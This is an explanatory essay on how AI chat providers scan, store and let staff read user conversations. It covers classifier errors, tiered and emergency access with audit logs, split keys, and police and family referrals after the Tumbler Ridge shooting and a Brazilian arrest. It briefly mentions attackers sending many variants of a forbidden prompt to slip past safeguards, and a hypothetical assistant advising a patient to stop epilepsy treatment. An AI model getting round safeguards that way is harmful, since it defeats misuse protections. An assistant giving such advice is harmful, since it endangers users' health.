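An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Published tests of these detectors rarely compare results across languages, ages or ethnic backgrounds, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Akpinar and colleagues used only English conversations from WildChat, and Moore and colleagues left out chat logs in other languages. *SuiChat-CN* tests models in Chinese, but good results there would not show that the same models do equally well in Turkish.

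Suppose a fifth of the invented service's users write in languages the classifier handles badly, so its recall for them is 70 percent and its false-alarm rate is 2 percent. It would miss 9,000 of the 30,000 people in that group who are planning suicide, instead of 3,000, and wrongly flag twice as many of the others. Overall recall would fall only from 90 to 86 percent, which a provider might not think worth investigating.

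There is better evidence that writing style matters. Akpinar and colleagues used a language model to judge conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. The model flagged 26.7 percent of the chatbot's replies for claiming to have a physical body. Most of the flagged replies contained role-play actions between asterisks, which the model may have taken literally. Clio likewise found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged people playing Dungeons & Dragons. People who write fiction, role-play or make dark jokes with an assistant probably face a higher risk of a stranger reading their chats.

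### Whether scanning is an intrusion

People disagree about whether software invades someone's privacy by reading a conversation that no person reads. On one view, only reading by a person counts as an invasion. Anthropic's privacy page fits this view because it limits when employees can read conversations, but not when classifiers can. By default, employees cannot read conversations unless the user has agreed to share them as feedback or designated safety staff need them to enforce the rules.

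There is a good case for flagging conversations automatically. The assistant already has to process every word to answer, and screening by a classifier doesn't expose the conversation to a person who might recognise the user or gossip about them. In the 2014 experiment with the animated interviewer, participants were less afraid of being judged when they believed only a computer was involved.

But the computer in that experiment could do nothing to them afterwards. On the other view, any reading that can have consequences is an intrusion, whoever or whatever does it. ChatGPT now suspends an account for 24 hours if the user tries to get material that sexualises children. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says that the company may temporarily apply stricter filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, and that its detection models produce both false positives and false negatives.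 A flag can also lead to police involvement. The women who worried that a chatbot would flag their questions about abortion were worried about what could happen to them afterwards, as well as about an employee reading the questions.

Akpinar and colleagues propose a compromise in which software scans only the assistant's replies and nobody uses the results to judge individual users. This would reduce the consequences of scanning, but it would not keep the subject of a conversation private. A reply about stopping epilepsy medicine, for example, would still reveal the librarian's illness. The compromise would also do little for someone in Case A who needs help tonight.

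The view that counts consequences seems closer to what users have reason to fear, though the consequences vary widely in severity. A helpline banner that leaves no record does a user almost no harm, even if the classifier was wrong. A suicide score that stays on an account for years is more serious, because a future employee could look it up and a court could demand it. Anthropic's safety team recognises part of this problem by restricting access to its summaries as tightly as to the original conversations.

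What a provider should count depends on which view it takes. In Case A, the stronger model reduces the number of people whose chats a reviewer opens from 1.13 million to about 135,000. If only human reading matters, the other million have lost nothing. But if the classifier's flag stays on their accounts, each of them has a record linking them to suicide. That link is wrong for all but the 20,250 whom the stronger model dropped by mistake. The provider could delete those flags after a few days, once it has checked a sample for mistakes.

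## Limiting staff access and allowing it in emergencies

Reviewers on the invented service open the chats of about 135,000 flagged users a week, after the stronger model has screened out most of the mistaken flags. That takes about 280 full-time readers, and the provider also employs engineers, analysts and support staff who need some data to do their jobs. Any of them might know a user personally or take a bribe.

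Two kinds of rules can limit what staff see. Tiered access lets some staff see more than others, for stated purposes. Break-glass access, named after the glass cover over a fire alarm, lets staff open a normally closed record in an emergency if they give a reason and somebody checks it afterwards.

### What employees have done with private records

The best-documented abuses happened at companies that held other kinds of private data. Until 2017, the home-camera company Ring let every employee and hundreds of contractors watch any customer's videos, according to a complaint the US Federal Trade Commission filed in 2023. One employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, looking for cameras with names like "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, a supervisor at first said it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts.

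Facebook fired 52 employees between January 2014 and August 2015 for misusing their access to user data, according to Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang's *An Ugly Truth* (2021). Many were men looking up women they were interested in. In 2019, US prosecutors alleged that a Twitter engineer acting for Saudi Arabia had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, although his job was to keep the site running.

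These cases can't show how common such abuse is, since they include only people who were caught. But at all three companies, people could open records they didn't need for their work and choose whose. At Ring, a manager who heard about the behaviour did not recognise it as abuse, because nobody had defined normal access.

### A design with five tiers

The table shows one way to divide access on the invented service. The time limits are judgement calls, and a smaller provider might need different ones.

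| What staff can see | Who sees it, and why | Who approves | Time limit | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only | Analysts tracking known harms | Data-protection lead | One year | Each query and how much of the privacy budget it used |
| Group summaries | Researchers looking for new patterns | Head of research, for each project | 90 days | The questions asked and the clusters viewed |
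| De-identified excerpts | Subject specialists checking a suspicion or reading a random sample | Privacy officer outside the team | 30 days, with a maximum number of excerpts | Each excerpt opened and what the specialist concluded |
| Flagged conversations | Trained safety reviewers deciding a case | Safety manager admits reviewers, and software assigns the cases | 72 hours per case | Each message opened, the decision and the reason |
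| Full account history | Senior investigators assessing a serious danger | A senior person in another department | Four hours, renewable | The written reason, every search and message, and the outcome |

An analyst would see the librarian with epilepsy only as part of a count, and a researcher might see a cluster of conversations about medication side effects. A pharmacist with access to excerpts could read what the assistant told the librarian about her tablets, but not her account details or the name of her town. Safety reviewers would not see her conversation, because no classifier flagged it, and nobody would have grounds to open her account history.

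Only senior investigators can look someone up by name. Safety reviewers get their cases from a queue, so a reviewer can read a former partner's chats only if a classifier flags them and the software assigns him that case. These limits would have stopped the Ring employee, who could search for the cameras he wanted.

A pharmacist who finds an urgent danger in a de-identified excerpt can't tell whose conversation it is. The excerpt therefore needs a case number that a safety reviewer can trace to the account but she can't. She sends the reviewer the number with a sentence about what worried her. The reviewer decides whether to act and doesn't tell her the user's name.

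The 72-hour limit applies to the reviewer's permission. The provider may need to keep the record for longer, for example in case the user appeals. Anthropic may keep a Claude Code session flagged for a policy violation for up to two years, even for an organisation with a zero-retention agreement. Keeping a record that long carries a risk, but the risk is smaller if the reviewer can open it only during the first three days.

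### How an emergency request would work

Suppose that on day 46, the day after the violent scene in Case C, the former employer's security manager forwards a threatening email to the provider. The writer mentions having asked the assistant about the building, and the writer's email address matches an account. The procedure would run as follows.

1. **Trigger.** The provider has listed in advance what counts as an emergency, such as a specific threat to someone's life. The email qualifies. A journalist's question about a famous user would not.
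2. **Written reason.** Before seeing anything, the investigator writes down what the danger is, what the account might show, and why a narrower search would not be enough. "Safety check" is not an acceptable reason.
3. **Second approver.** A senior person in another department reads the reason and agrees or refuses. The provider keeps someone on duty for this at all hours.
4. **Narrow scope.** The system opens one account and the last 60 days of conversations. It leaves out voice recordings and uploaded photographs unless the investigator asks for them separately.
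5. **Automatic expiry.** Access ends after four hours. Continuing takes a new reason and a new approval.
6. **A log the investigator cannot alter.** The system writes each entry before it releases the text, and sends it to a separate computer that another team runs.
7. **Independent review.** Within three working days, somebody outside the safety team compares the reason with what the investigator opened. That person reports to the board or an outside auditor.
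8. **Notice to the user.** The provider tells the user what it opened and why, once doing so is safe.

*Logging and tracing in health registries* (2017) describes a good minimum for the log. In Norwegian health registers that hold sensitive personal data, the log shows who opened the data, when, which data they opened and why. To make tampering visible, the provider can add to each entry a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who edited an old entry would then have to recalculate every later fingerprint. If the provider sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day, the auditor could detect even this, because the recalculated fingerprints would not match the auditor's copy.

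Requiring a second approver delays access. An investigator reading about a possible attack can usually wait ten minutes, unlike a doctor with an unconscious patient, who cannot wait for a colleague's signature. If no approver answers within that time, the system could give the investigator access and alert the head of the department. Investigators could easily come to rely on this exception, so the provider should count how often they use it.

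Notifying the user is the step a provider has most reason to skip, because it invites complaints, but it's also the only step that gives the user a chance to object. Patients in northern Norway can see online who has opened their hospital record. An AI provider could not always notify users so promptly. Telling the user in Case C immediately might lead him to carry out an attack sooner, and a cold message about a chat log could hurt someone who was suicidal last week. The provider could delay such notices and have the independent reviewer reconsider each delay every 90 days. If the investigator found that the user was writing a novel rather than planning an attack, there would usually be no reason to delay.

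### How exceptions became routine in hospitals

Hospitals have used emergency access for decades, and their experience is discouraging. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to capture in strict rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass the rules when a patient's life may depend on it. Writing better rules is difficult. In *A Case Study in Access Control Requirements for a Health Information System* (2004), Evered and Bogeholz tried to give each person in a small real system only the access they needed, and ended up with very complex constraints.

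*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such exceptions. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to be exceptional. The log was so large, and the reasons in it so vague, that it was difficult to audit properly. Requiring a written reason deters misuse only if somebody reads the reasons, and staff who learn that nobody does will probably write less and less.

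Another Norwegian report, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, simulated an audit of the log of expanded access at a large hospital. Checking every entry was not feasible, and checking even a few percent was a very large job.

The same thing could happen to an AI provider. Suppose investigators open the full account history of one in every 1,000 of the 135,000 flagged users, and an independent reviewer spends half an hour checking each case. The checks take about 68 hours a week, which is work for two people. If investigators open the history of one flagged user in ten, the checks take 6,750 hours a week and about 170 people. The provider would then be tempted to check only a sample. If it checked 2 percent of cases, an employee who looked up a former partner once would have a 98 percent chance of escaping review. An employee who did it 50 times would still have a 36 percent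 chance of escaping review every time.

Software can improve the selection of accesses for review. In a hospital, it can look for an appointment or referral that connects a doctor to the patient and flag only the accesses without one. An AI provider's software could look for a case number, and for signs that the employee knows the user, such as a shared address or former workplace. Checking for personal ties would intrude on staff privacy and would still miss indirect ones, such as a friend of a friend.

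The better remedy is to put predictable needs into the ordinary rules. Both the thesis and the simulation support basing access on how the work is done. Safety reviewers often need context to judge a flag. A violent scene is less worrying if the user has been writing the same novel since March than if last week's chat was full of rage at a former employer. If reviewers can see last week's chat only by declaring an emergency, they will declare thousands of them. The tier for flagged conversations should therefore include a fixed amount of context, such as the user's other flagged messages from the past 60 days. Emergency requests can then remain rare enough for someone to check every one.

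A provider has some advantages over a hospital, since fewer of its staff legitimately need to see any given record and most of its decisions can wait for a second opinion. If emergency access still becomes routine, the most likely cause is that managers want cases closed quickly.

### What providers say they do

The largest providers all promise some limits on staff access, but they publish different amounts of detail.

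| Service | When people may read conversations | Published limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | With consent, or to enforce the usage policy | Designated safety staff who need to know |
| Claude's Mythos-class models, under the June 2026 business rule | Through a controlled route, such as after an automated flag | A small approved group, and a log they cannot alter |
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | For abuse or security, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, model improvement | Authorised staff and contractors, with all access logged |
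| Gemini | To improve services, unless the user turns this off, and for safety | Chats separated from the account before contractors get them |
| Models on Microsoft's Azure cloud | After a flag, or as part of a possibly abusive pattern | Lookup by request number, secure workstations, and approval by a manager |
| Copilot, older consumer app | For product improvement and safety, with no opt-out | Trained experts for product review |

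The rule for Mythos-class models comes closest to the emergency procedure above. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026, requires organisations that previously had zero data retention to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days if they want to use these models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them. Each time an approved reviewer reads them, the system records the access in a tamper-proof log that reviewers "cannot suppress or modify". Anthropic argues that it needs the data because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work.

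The rule doesn't cover consumer plans, where Anthropic already kept conversations. For those plans, Anthropic promises strict access controls and says it limits access to staff who need to know. It does not mention a log that reviewers cannot alter, so the librarian has no promise of one, though one may exist.

OpenAI says it logs and monitors all access to consumer content and requires security and privacy training before granting access. This goes further than many companies' policies. OpenAI's statement leaves open who checks the log, how often, and whether someone who reads the content could change the log.

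Microsoft gives the most practical detail for the models it hosts on Azure. Reviewers retrieve conversations one at a time by request number, from specially secured workstations, and need "just-in-time" approval, which is granted for a particular need instead of permanently. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. The weakness is that team managers give the approval, and a manager who wants a queue cleared has more reason to say yes than someone in another department would.

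Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives users little control over who reads their chats. Turning off "Keep Activity" stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve Google's services, but people may still read them to protect Google, its users or the public. Once a reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their copy. Google separates the chat from the user's account, but the text may still reveal who wrote it.

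Microsoft likewise gives users of its older consumer Copilot app no way to opt out of human review. It also has outside research organisations examine Copilot conversations, for example to understand how people look for extremist content. An arrangement like this could help find harms that no one has named yet, if the outside readers saw only de-identified excerpts and a log recorded what they opened.

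None of these policies guarantees consumers a second approver from another department, an independent review of each access, or a notice afterwards. Under the June rule, however, eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and "access transparency" logs that show when Anthropic's staff open their data.

The data retention rule drove away companies that handled sensitive data, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. In September 2026, less than three months after the rule began, Anthropic announced a replacement for eligible businesses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent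 traffic for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials, and sends any alert to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

OpenAI had previewed a similar system in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's staff will receive only the category and severity of an alert, never the flagged text. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them. Under another exception, described in OpenAI's guide for developers, the company can withdraw a particular customer's zero-retention terms for certain models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first tell the customer in writing, and can then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. This works like an emergency procedure for a whole organisation, which receives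 notice that consumers don't get.

A bank can now stop the provider's employees from reading its traffic, while a person who tells ChatGPT or Claude about a suicide plan relies on the provider's published policy. Banks probably got better terms first because they have lawyers and large contracts. The design would be hard to extend to consumers because somebody still has to handle the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that this job now falls to the customer's security team, which a private user doesn't have. And for an employee who confides in an assistant on a work account, the employer may be the reader they least want.

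### Splitting the key

All the rules so far depend on software that the provider controls. An administrator who can change that software could skip the second approver. Cryptography can make this much harder by ensuring that no single person has the key.

The standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The system picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. It gives the first person the point (1, 11), the second (2, 15) and the third (3, 19), then destroys the original key. Any two of them can recover the key by drawing the line through their points and finding where it crosses the vertical axis. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of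 arithmetic that wraps around, so that even the size of a share reveals nothing about the key. To require three people instead of two, the system uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

The provider could give one share to the head of safety, one to the privacy officer and one to an outside organisation, and require two of them to open any account history. If each holder is reachable within an hour 90 percent of the time, at least two of the three will be available 97 percent of the time. Requiring all three would lower that to 73 percent, which is too low for emergencies.

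Splitting the key has several weaknesses. If two holders combine their shares on one computer, anyone who copies the resulting key can reuse it, so it is better for each holder to perform part of the decryption without revealing their share. Two dishonest holders can still collude, and a court can order holders to cooperate. If the provider also keeps a copy of earlier chats outside the scheme so that the assistant can remember them, an administrator can read that copy without the split key. The scheme therefore works best when combined with sealed hardware or a key on the user's device.

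Split keys also work only if requests are rare. An outside key holder can think carefully about 135 requests a week, but one who receives 13,500 will approve them automatically, so staff will get access without anyone outside having considered whether they should.

### Contents that unlock after enough matches

A different design removes the human decision about when to open a record. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse in photos that users uploaded to iCloud. The iPhone would compare each photo's fingerprint with a scrambled list of the fingerprints of known abuse images, without being able to detect a match. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a low-quality copy of the picture.

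Each voucher had two layers of encryption. Apple's servers could remove the outer layer only if the photo matched the list. Each match also gave Apple one share of a secret key for that account, and Apple needed about 30 shares to open the inner layer and see any of the pictures. The phone also sent some fake matches so that Apple could not tell how many real ones an account had. Once an account passed the threshold, a person would look at the matching copies before reporting anyone. Apple aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year.

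Security researchers objected that a government could pressure Apple to add other images to the list, such as political posters. Within weeks, some also produced harmless pictures whose fingerprints matched those of other images. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

This could be adapted to conversations, so that nobody can read a user's chats until a classifier has flagged enough of them. Wrong flags would rarely expose a user's chats, as long as the errors were random. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of conversations, a user with ten conversations a week would collect about five wrong flags a year, and the chance of reaching 30 would again be less than one in a trillion.

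But a classifier will wrongly flag some users more often than others. If it flags a fifth of a crime novelist's conversations, her chats will unlock after 15 weeks. The user in Case C had only a few relevant conversations, so he would never reach the threshold of 30 flags. If the provider lowered the threshold to three to catch him, about 89 percent of ordinary users would reach it within a year. People in Case A have only one relevant conversation each, so any threshold above one would miss them all.

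Apple's method is suited to detecting people who collect many copies of known material, because one match is weak evidence but 30 are strong evidence. However, even a single conversation about suicide or a planned attack can be serious. A threshold might still help against repetitive abuse, such as the coordinated spam accounts that Anthropic found.

### When there is no reason to look

An emergency procedure starts with a suspicion about somebody. In Case C, it can work well once the threatening email leads to the account, because an investigator with 60 days of records can then read all three conversations together. Without the email, the best hope would be a flag on day 20 or day 45.

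In Case B, the librarian has done nothing wrong, the assistant's reply sounds kind, and no one appears to be about to die, so an investigator could not honestly write a reason for opening her account.

Suppose a neurologist does write to the provider, and the librarian agrees to let its staff read her conversation. They could then see what went wrong, but their narrow access wouldn't let them open the other 499 users' accounts to look for the same advice. That restriction is right because it protects everyone else. The investigator should instead describe the pattern to the staff who run the classifiers, who can search for it across the whole service.

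If no neurologist writes, a person will probably find the pattern only by reading ordinary, unflagged health conversations. In the five-tier design, specialists such as pharmacists read de-identified excerpts of these conversations.

A cautious provider is more likely to leave out this tier than any other, because it lets people read the chats of users whom nobody suspects of anything. Microsoft's rule for Azure would keep reviewers out of the librarian's chat, and so would Anthropic's default for consumers unless she had agreed to share it. Either rule protects her from curious employees, but the assistant could go on telling people like her to stop their treatment.

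## Deciding when to tell family or police

Suppose the investigator in Case C has read all three conversations and thinks the user may attack his former employer. Closing the user's account wouldn't protect the employer's staff, so the provider has to tell someone outside its own company. A call to the police could lead to a search or an arrest, which the provider can't undo if the user turns out to be writing a novel.

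A provider can fail by staying silent about a real danger or by reporting someone harmless. OpenAI has admitted to the first kind of failure, and a case in Brazil may turn out to be the second.

### The account OpenAI closed before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 there was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Police say the shooter killed eight people and then died by suicide, according to AllMind's *OpenAI chief apologizes for not reporting shooting suspect to police*.

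OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the authorities published the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave it to the police.

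The first steps of the process worked. Software flagged one account among hundreds of millions, and a person reviewed it. A better classifier or a larger review team would probably not have changed the outcome in June, because the reviewers saw the case and judged that it fell below the threshold.

Closing the account without a referral was also a poor compromise. A ban makes sense for someone who has broken the rules but poses no danger. If the person might be dangerous, a ban alerts them that the company has noticed but alerts no one else. It also makes them harder to monitor, since they can open another account or move to another assistant. A provider that bans someone over violence and decides against a referral should at least schedule a second review and search for new accounts in the meantime.

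Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months to act on it, but they might have visited once and found nothing.

### What OpenAI admits and what others allege

OpenAI admits that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account, told no one, and missed the second account. O'Leary also wrote that under the company's newer rules it would refer the June 2025 account to the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the community in April he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", and that the company's long post about violence a few days later did not mention Tumbler Ridge. Altman's apology does not concede that the law required OpenAI to alert the police.

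Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege in lawsuits that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026). In July, British Columbia hired law firms in Canada and the United States (Hitchins, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*, 2026). At the start of September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more suits. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

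British Columbia announced on 21 September that it was filing its own lawsuit against OpenAI in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). The suit concerns OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, also said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A refusal would fit OpenAI's published policy of giving governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency. But those conversations are the best evidence of whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision or missed something obvious. The lawsuits may force OpenAI to produce them.

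### How the threshold changed

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's policy in 2025 was that it could report someone to the police if a human reviewer decided that they posed an imminent threat to others. By February 2026, OpenAI had loosened the criteria.

| | June 2025 | February 2026 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| What the conversations must show | "Credible and imminent planning" | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
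| Target, means and timing | Reviewers apparently looked for them | The user need not mention them |
| Who judges difficult cases | Human reviewers | Reviewers, helped by mental health and behavioural experts |

The important change is that the rule now depends on risk rather than planning. Someone can be dangerous without typing out a plan, and users have little reason to state a target, a weapon and a date in the same chat. The user in Case C never does. His conversations would almost certainly not have qualified under the older rule, but they might under the newer one if a reviewer saw all three conversations together.

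Both versions require the danger to be imminent, which is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's statement about the June account. The shooting came eight months after the ban, which few people would call imminent. Perhaps the conversations suggested that violence was close, or perhaps OpenAI now uses the word more loosely. A dangerous account is also easier to recognise after its owner has killed people. Reviewers who read the same messages today without knowing what followed might still disagree about them.

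O'Leary dates the work with experts on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so some of it probably preceded the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have caught its mistake by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review, which would be an easy precaution because the provider has already found and read these cases.

A lower threshold also means reporting more innocent people. The invented service in the earlier example had 100 users planning violence, and its reviewers received flags for 77 of them along with 200 wrong flags each week. Suppose the reviewers refer a quarter of the real cases and 1 percent of the wrong flags under a strict rule. Under a flexible rule, suppose they refer three-quarters of the real cases and 10 percent of the wrong flags.

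| | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Users planning violence whom the provider reports each week | 19 | 58 |
| Innocent users whom it reports each week | 2 | 20 |
| Innocent users whom it reports in a year | 104 | 1,040 |

The percentages are invented to illustrate a real trade-off. Most people would probably accept 18 more mistaken reports a week in exchange for reporting 39 more people who are planning violence, if a mistaken report meant a polite visit from a police officer. They might hesitate if it meant two months in jail. And some of the 58 people planning violence would never have acted on their plans.

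### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI published its first count of referrals to law enforcement on 30 October 2026, in a post titled "Community safety report and new protections for teens". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) summarises the post closely. The company made over 200 referrals between July and September. Governments sent it 146 requests for the content of conversations in the first half of the year. OpenAI may now volunteer information about users more often than governments request their conversations.

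For a service with more than one billion weekly users, 200 referrals is still a tiny number. The same rate on the invented service would produce about 20 referrals in three months, or between one and two a week. That is far fewer than even the strict rule in the table would produce, which suggests that OpenAI's threshold is still high, or that users planning violence are much rarer than one in a million.

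As Rijo points out, OpenAI has not disclosed which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to an arrest or how many concerned threats to a particular person. The company also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the looser criteria increased the number. It wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news reports as evidence, one about the Brazilian case and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes what is probably the same Florida case, in which a man told ChatGPT in detail how he would murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software detected the threat, the company told the FBI, and police arrested him. These two cases can show that some referrals concern serious threats, but OpenAI has not said how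 the other 198 or more turned out.

The first Community Safety Report should appear in early 2027 and cover July to December 2026, with further reports every six months. OpenAI has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to any particular statistic. The number of referrals alone would be of little use, because a provider could raise it by reporting more people. More useful figures would be how many accounts OpenAI banned over violence without telling the police, since the Tumbler Ridge account was one of them, and how many referrals the police closed after finding no danger.

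The same post announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. This milder response avoids involving the police on weak evidence, but it shares some of the weakness of the June 2025 ban, because the user can continue elsewhere and nobody has checked on them.

### Fifty-four days in a Brazilian jail

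For about two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and ending his own life. In one message he said he had offered someone money to kill him and the boy. According to Diniz's BBC report, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (2026), OpenAI's safety system raised an alert, the company told the FBI, and the FBI contacted Brazil. A cybercrime unit in the justice ministry passed the case to the state police on 16 June 2026, and they arrested the man three days later as he left his house. The police said he had planned to kill his son by the 20th.

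He spent 54 days in custody. On 13 August, a court released him because the police had not finished their investigation and prosecutors had not charged him. He has to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother.

BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) gives both sides. The head of the state's cybercrime police says officers confirmed everything the company had told them. At the man's property they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, which they thought might point to suicide. The man denies he meant to hurt his son. His lawyer says the man was talking nonsense to a chatbot, and that everyone would go to jail if this were a crime. Brazilian law normally doesn't punish people for planning a crime unless they have begun to carry it out. In September, investigators were still examining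 the man's phone to see whether he had really contacted a hired killer.

The court did not clear him, so this is not a proven false alarm. The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the messages were only fantasies, he lost 54 days for typing them into what he thought was a private conversation. OpenAI cites the case as a success, but nobody outside the investigation has enough evidence to say whether it was.

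This case was also unusually easy to refer. The messages named a victim and described a method, and the police believed there was a date, so OpenAI would probably have reported him under the old threshold too. If the evidence in a case like this is still unclear months later, the police will often find it much harder to resolve cases that qualify only under the looser rule.

### What to send and to whom

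According to a report that Rijo cites, the farmer's lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious omission, because a threat can look very different when the reader knows that the assistant had just invited the user to continue a story. The replies could also count against the provider if the assistant encouraged the farmer, which is a good reason not to let the provider leave them out.

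A referral should therefore include the relevant exchanges in full, enough of the surrounding conversation to show whether they might be fiction, and a statement of what the reviewer does not know. It shouldn't include the user's entire history. For Case C, the police would need the three conversations and the user's contact details, but not the questions he asked in March about a skin complaint.

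The provider should also send the information to an agency that can act. News of the farmer passed through the FBI and a ministry before it reached the local police, four days before the supposed date of the killing. For this reason, O'Leary promised the Canadian government a direct point of contact with its police. Providers would need similar arrangements in every country where they have many users, but some governments would abuse them. Where police arrest people for criticising the president, a channel for reporting murder threats could also put dissidents at risk, so the provider should decide in advance which agencies it will not approach.

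With the threatening email described in the previous section, Case C is fairly easy to decide. The former employer already knows about the threat and can go to the police, and the three conversations make the threat more credible. Without the email, a reviewer might see only the user's rage on day 20 and the violent scene on day 45. Reporting him for those alone would be hard to defend, because thousands of angry people also write fiction. The reviewer could open the full account history under the emergency procedure and report him only if something there, such as the question about the building, connected his anger to a real place or person.

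### Telling a parent or a chosen contact

A provider can tell someone who knows the user, a middle option between saying nothing and calling the police. OpenAI has built two ways to do this, one for teenagers and one for adults.

| Route | What sets it off | Who chose the recipient | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental notice about distress | Possible signs of acute distress in a teenager | The family, by linking accounts | Only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe |
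| Parental notice about violence | OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence | The family, by linking accounts | That OpenAI has deactivated the account |
| Trusted contact | Signs that an adult may be at risk of self-harm | The user | That the user may need support |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk to others | The provider | The user's identity and messages |

Software finds possible cases of distress among teenagers, and trained reviewers check them before anyone contacts a parent. OpenAI says that parents cannot read their teenager's conversations and that it sends these notices only in rare cases, by email, text message or phone alert. Constantin reports that notices about violence began in July 2026 and that OpenAI is working on another for when it pauses an account. According to NBC Palm Springs, OpenAI was also planning alerts about eating disorders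 in August.

OpenAI can send these notices only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says OpenAI automatically moves users to the teenage version if they give an age under 18 or its software estimates that they are under 18. A 15-year-old who never linked an account can therefore get this stricter version without any parent knowing, but OpenAI has no parent to notify.

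A notice can also go to the wrong person. A teenager may be in distress because a parent hits her, and an adult may have chosen as a trusted contact a partner who has since become controlling. Leaving details out of the notice helps, but even learning that the user has been confiding in someone could lead the recipient to harm them. Reviewers should be free to withhold a notice when the conversation suggests such a danger, and adults should be able to change their trusted contact without the old one finding out.

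A big advantage of a trusted contact is that the user agreed to it beforehand and chose somebody likely to respond kindly. But people have to set it up while they are well, and someone who hides suicidal thoughts from family and friends, as Sophie Rottenberg did, may not name a contact.

### Why suicide usually does not lead to a police call

OpenAI treats danger to oneself differently from danger to others. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that, under a policy announced in 2025, OpenAI does not contact the police when a user expresses suicidal intent. ChatGPT instead directs the user to professional help and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. For teenagers, however, the company may contact law enforcement if there is an imminent threat to life and it cannot reach a parent, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports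 increased sharply this year*.

One justification for keeping a suicidal adult's conversations private is that nobody else needs protecting. When a user threatens a former employer, the employer's claim to know can outweigh the user's privacy, but a suicidal adult is both the person in danger and the person whose confidence the provider would break. An unexpected visit from armed officers can also frighten someone in crisis or end in violence, and people who hear about such visits may stop telling the assistant how they feel.

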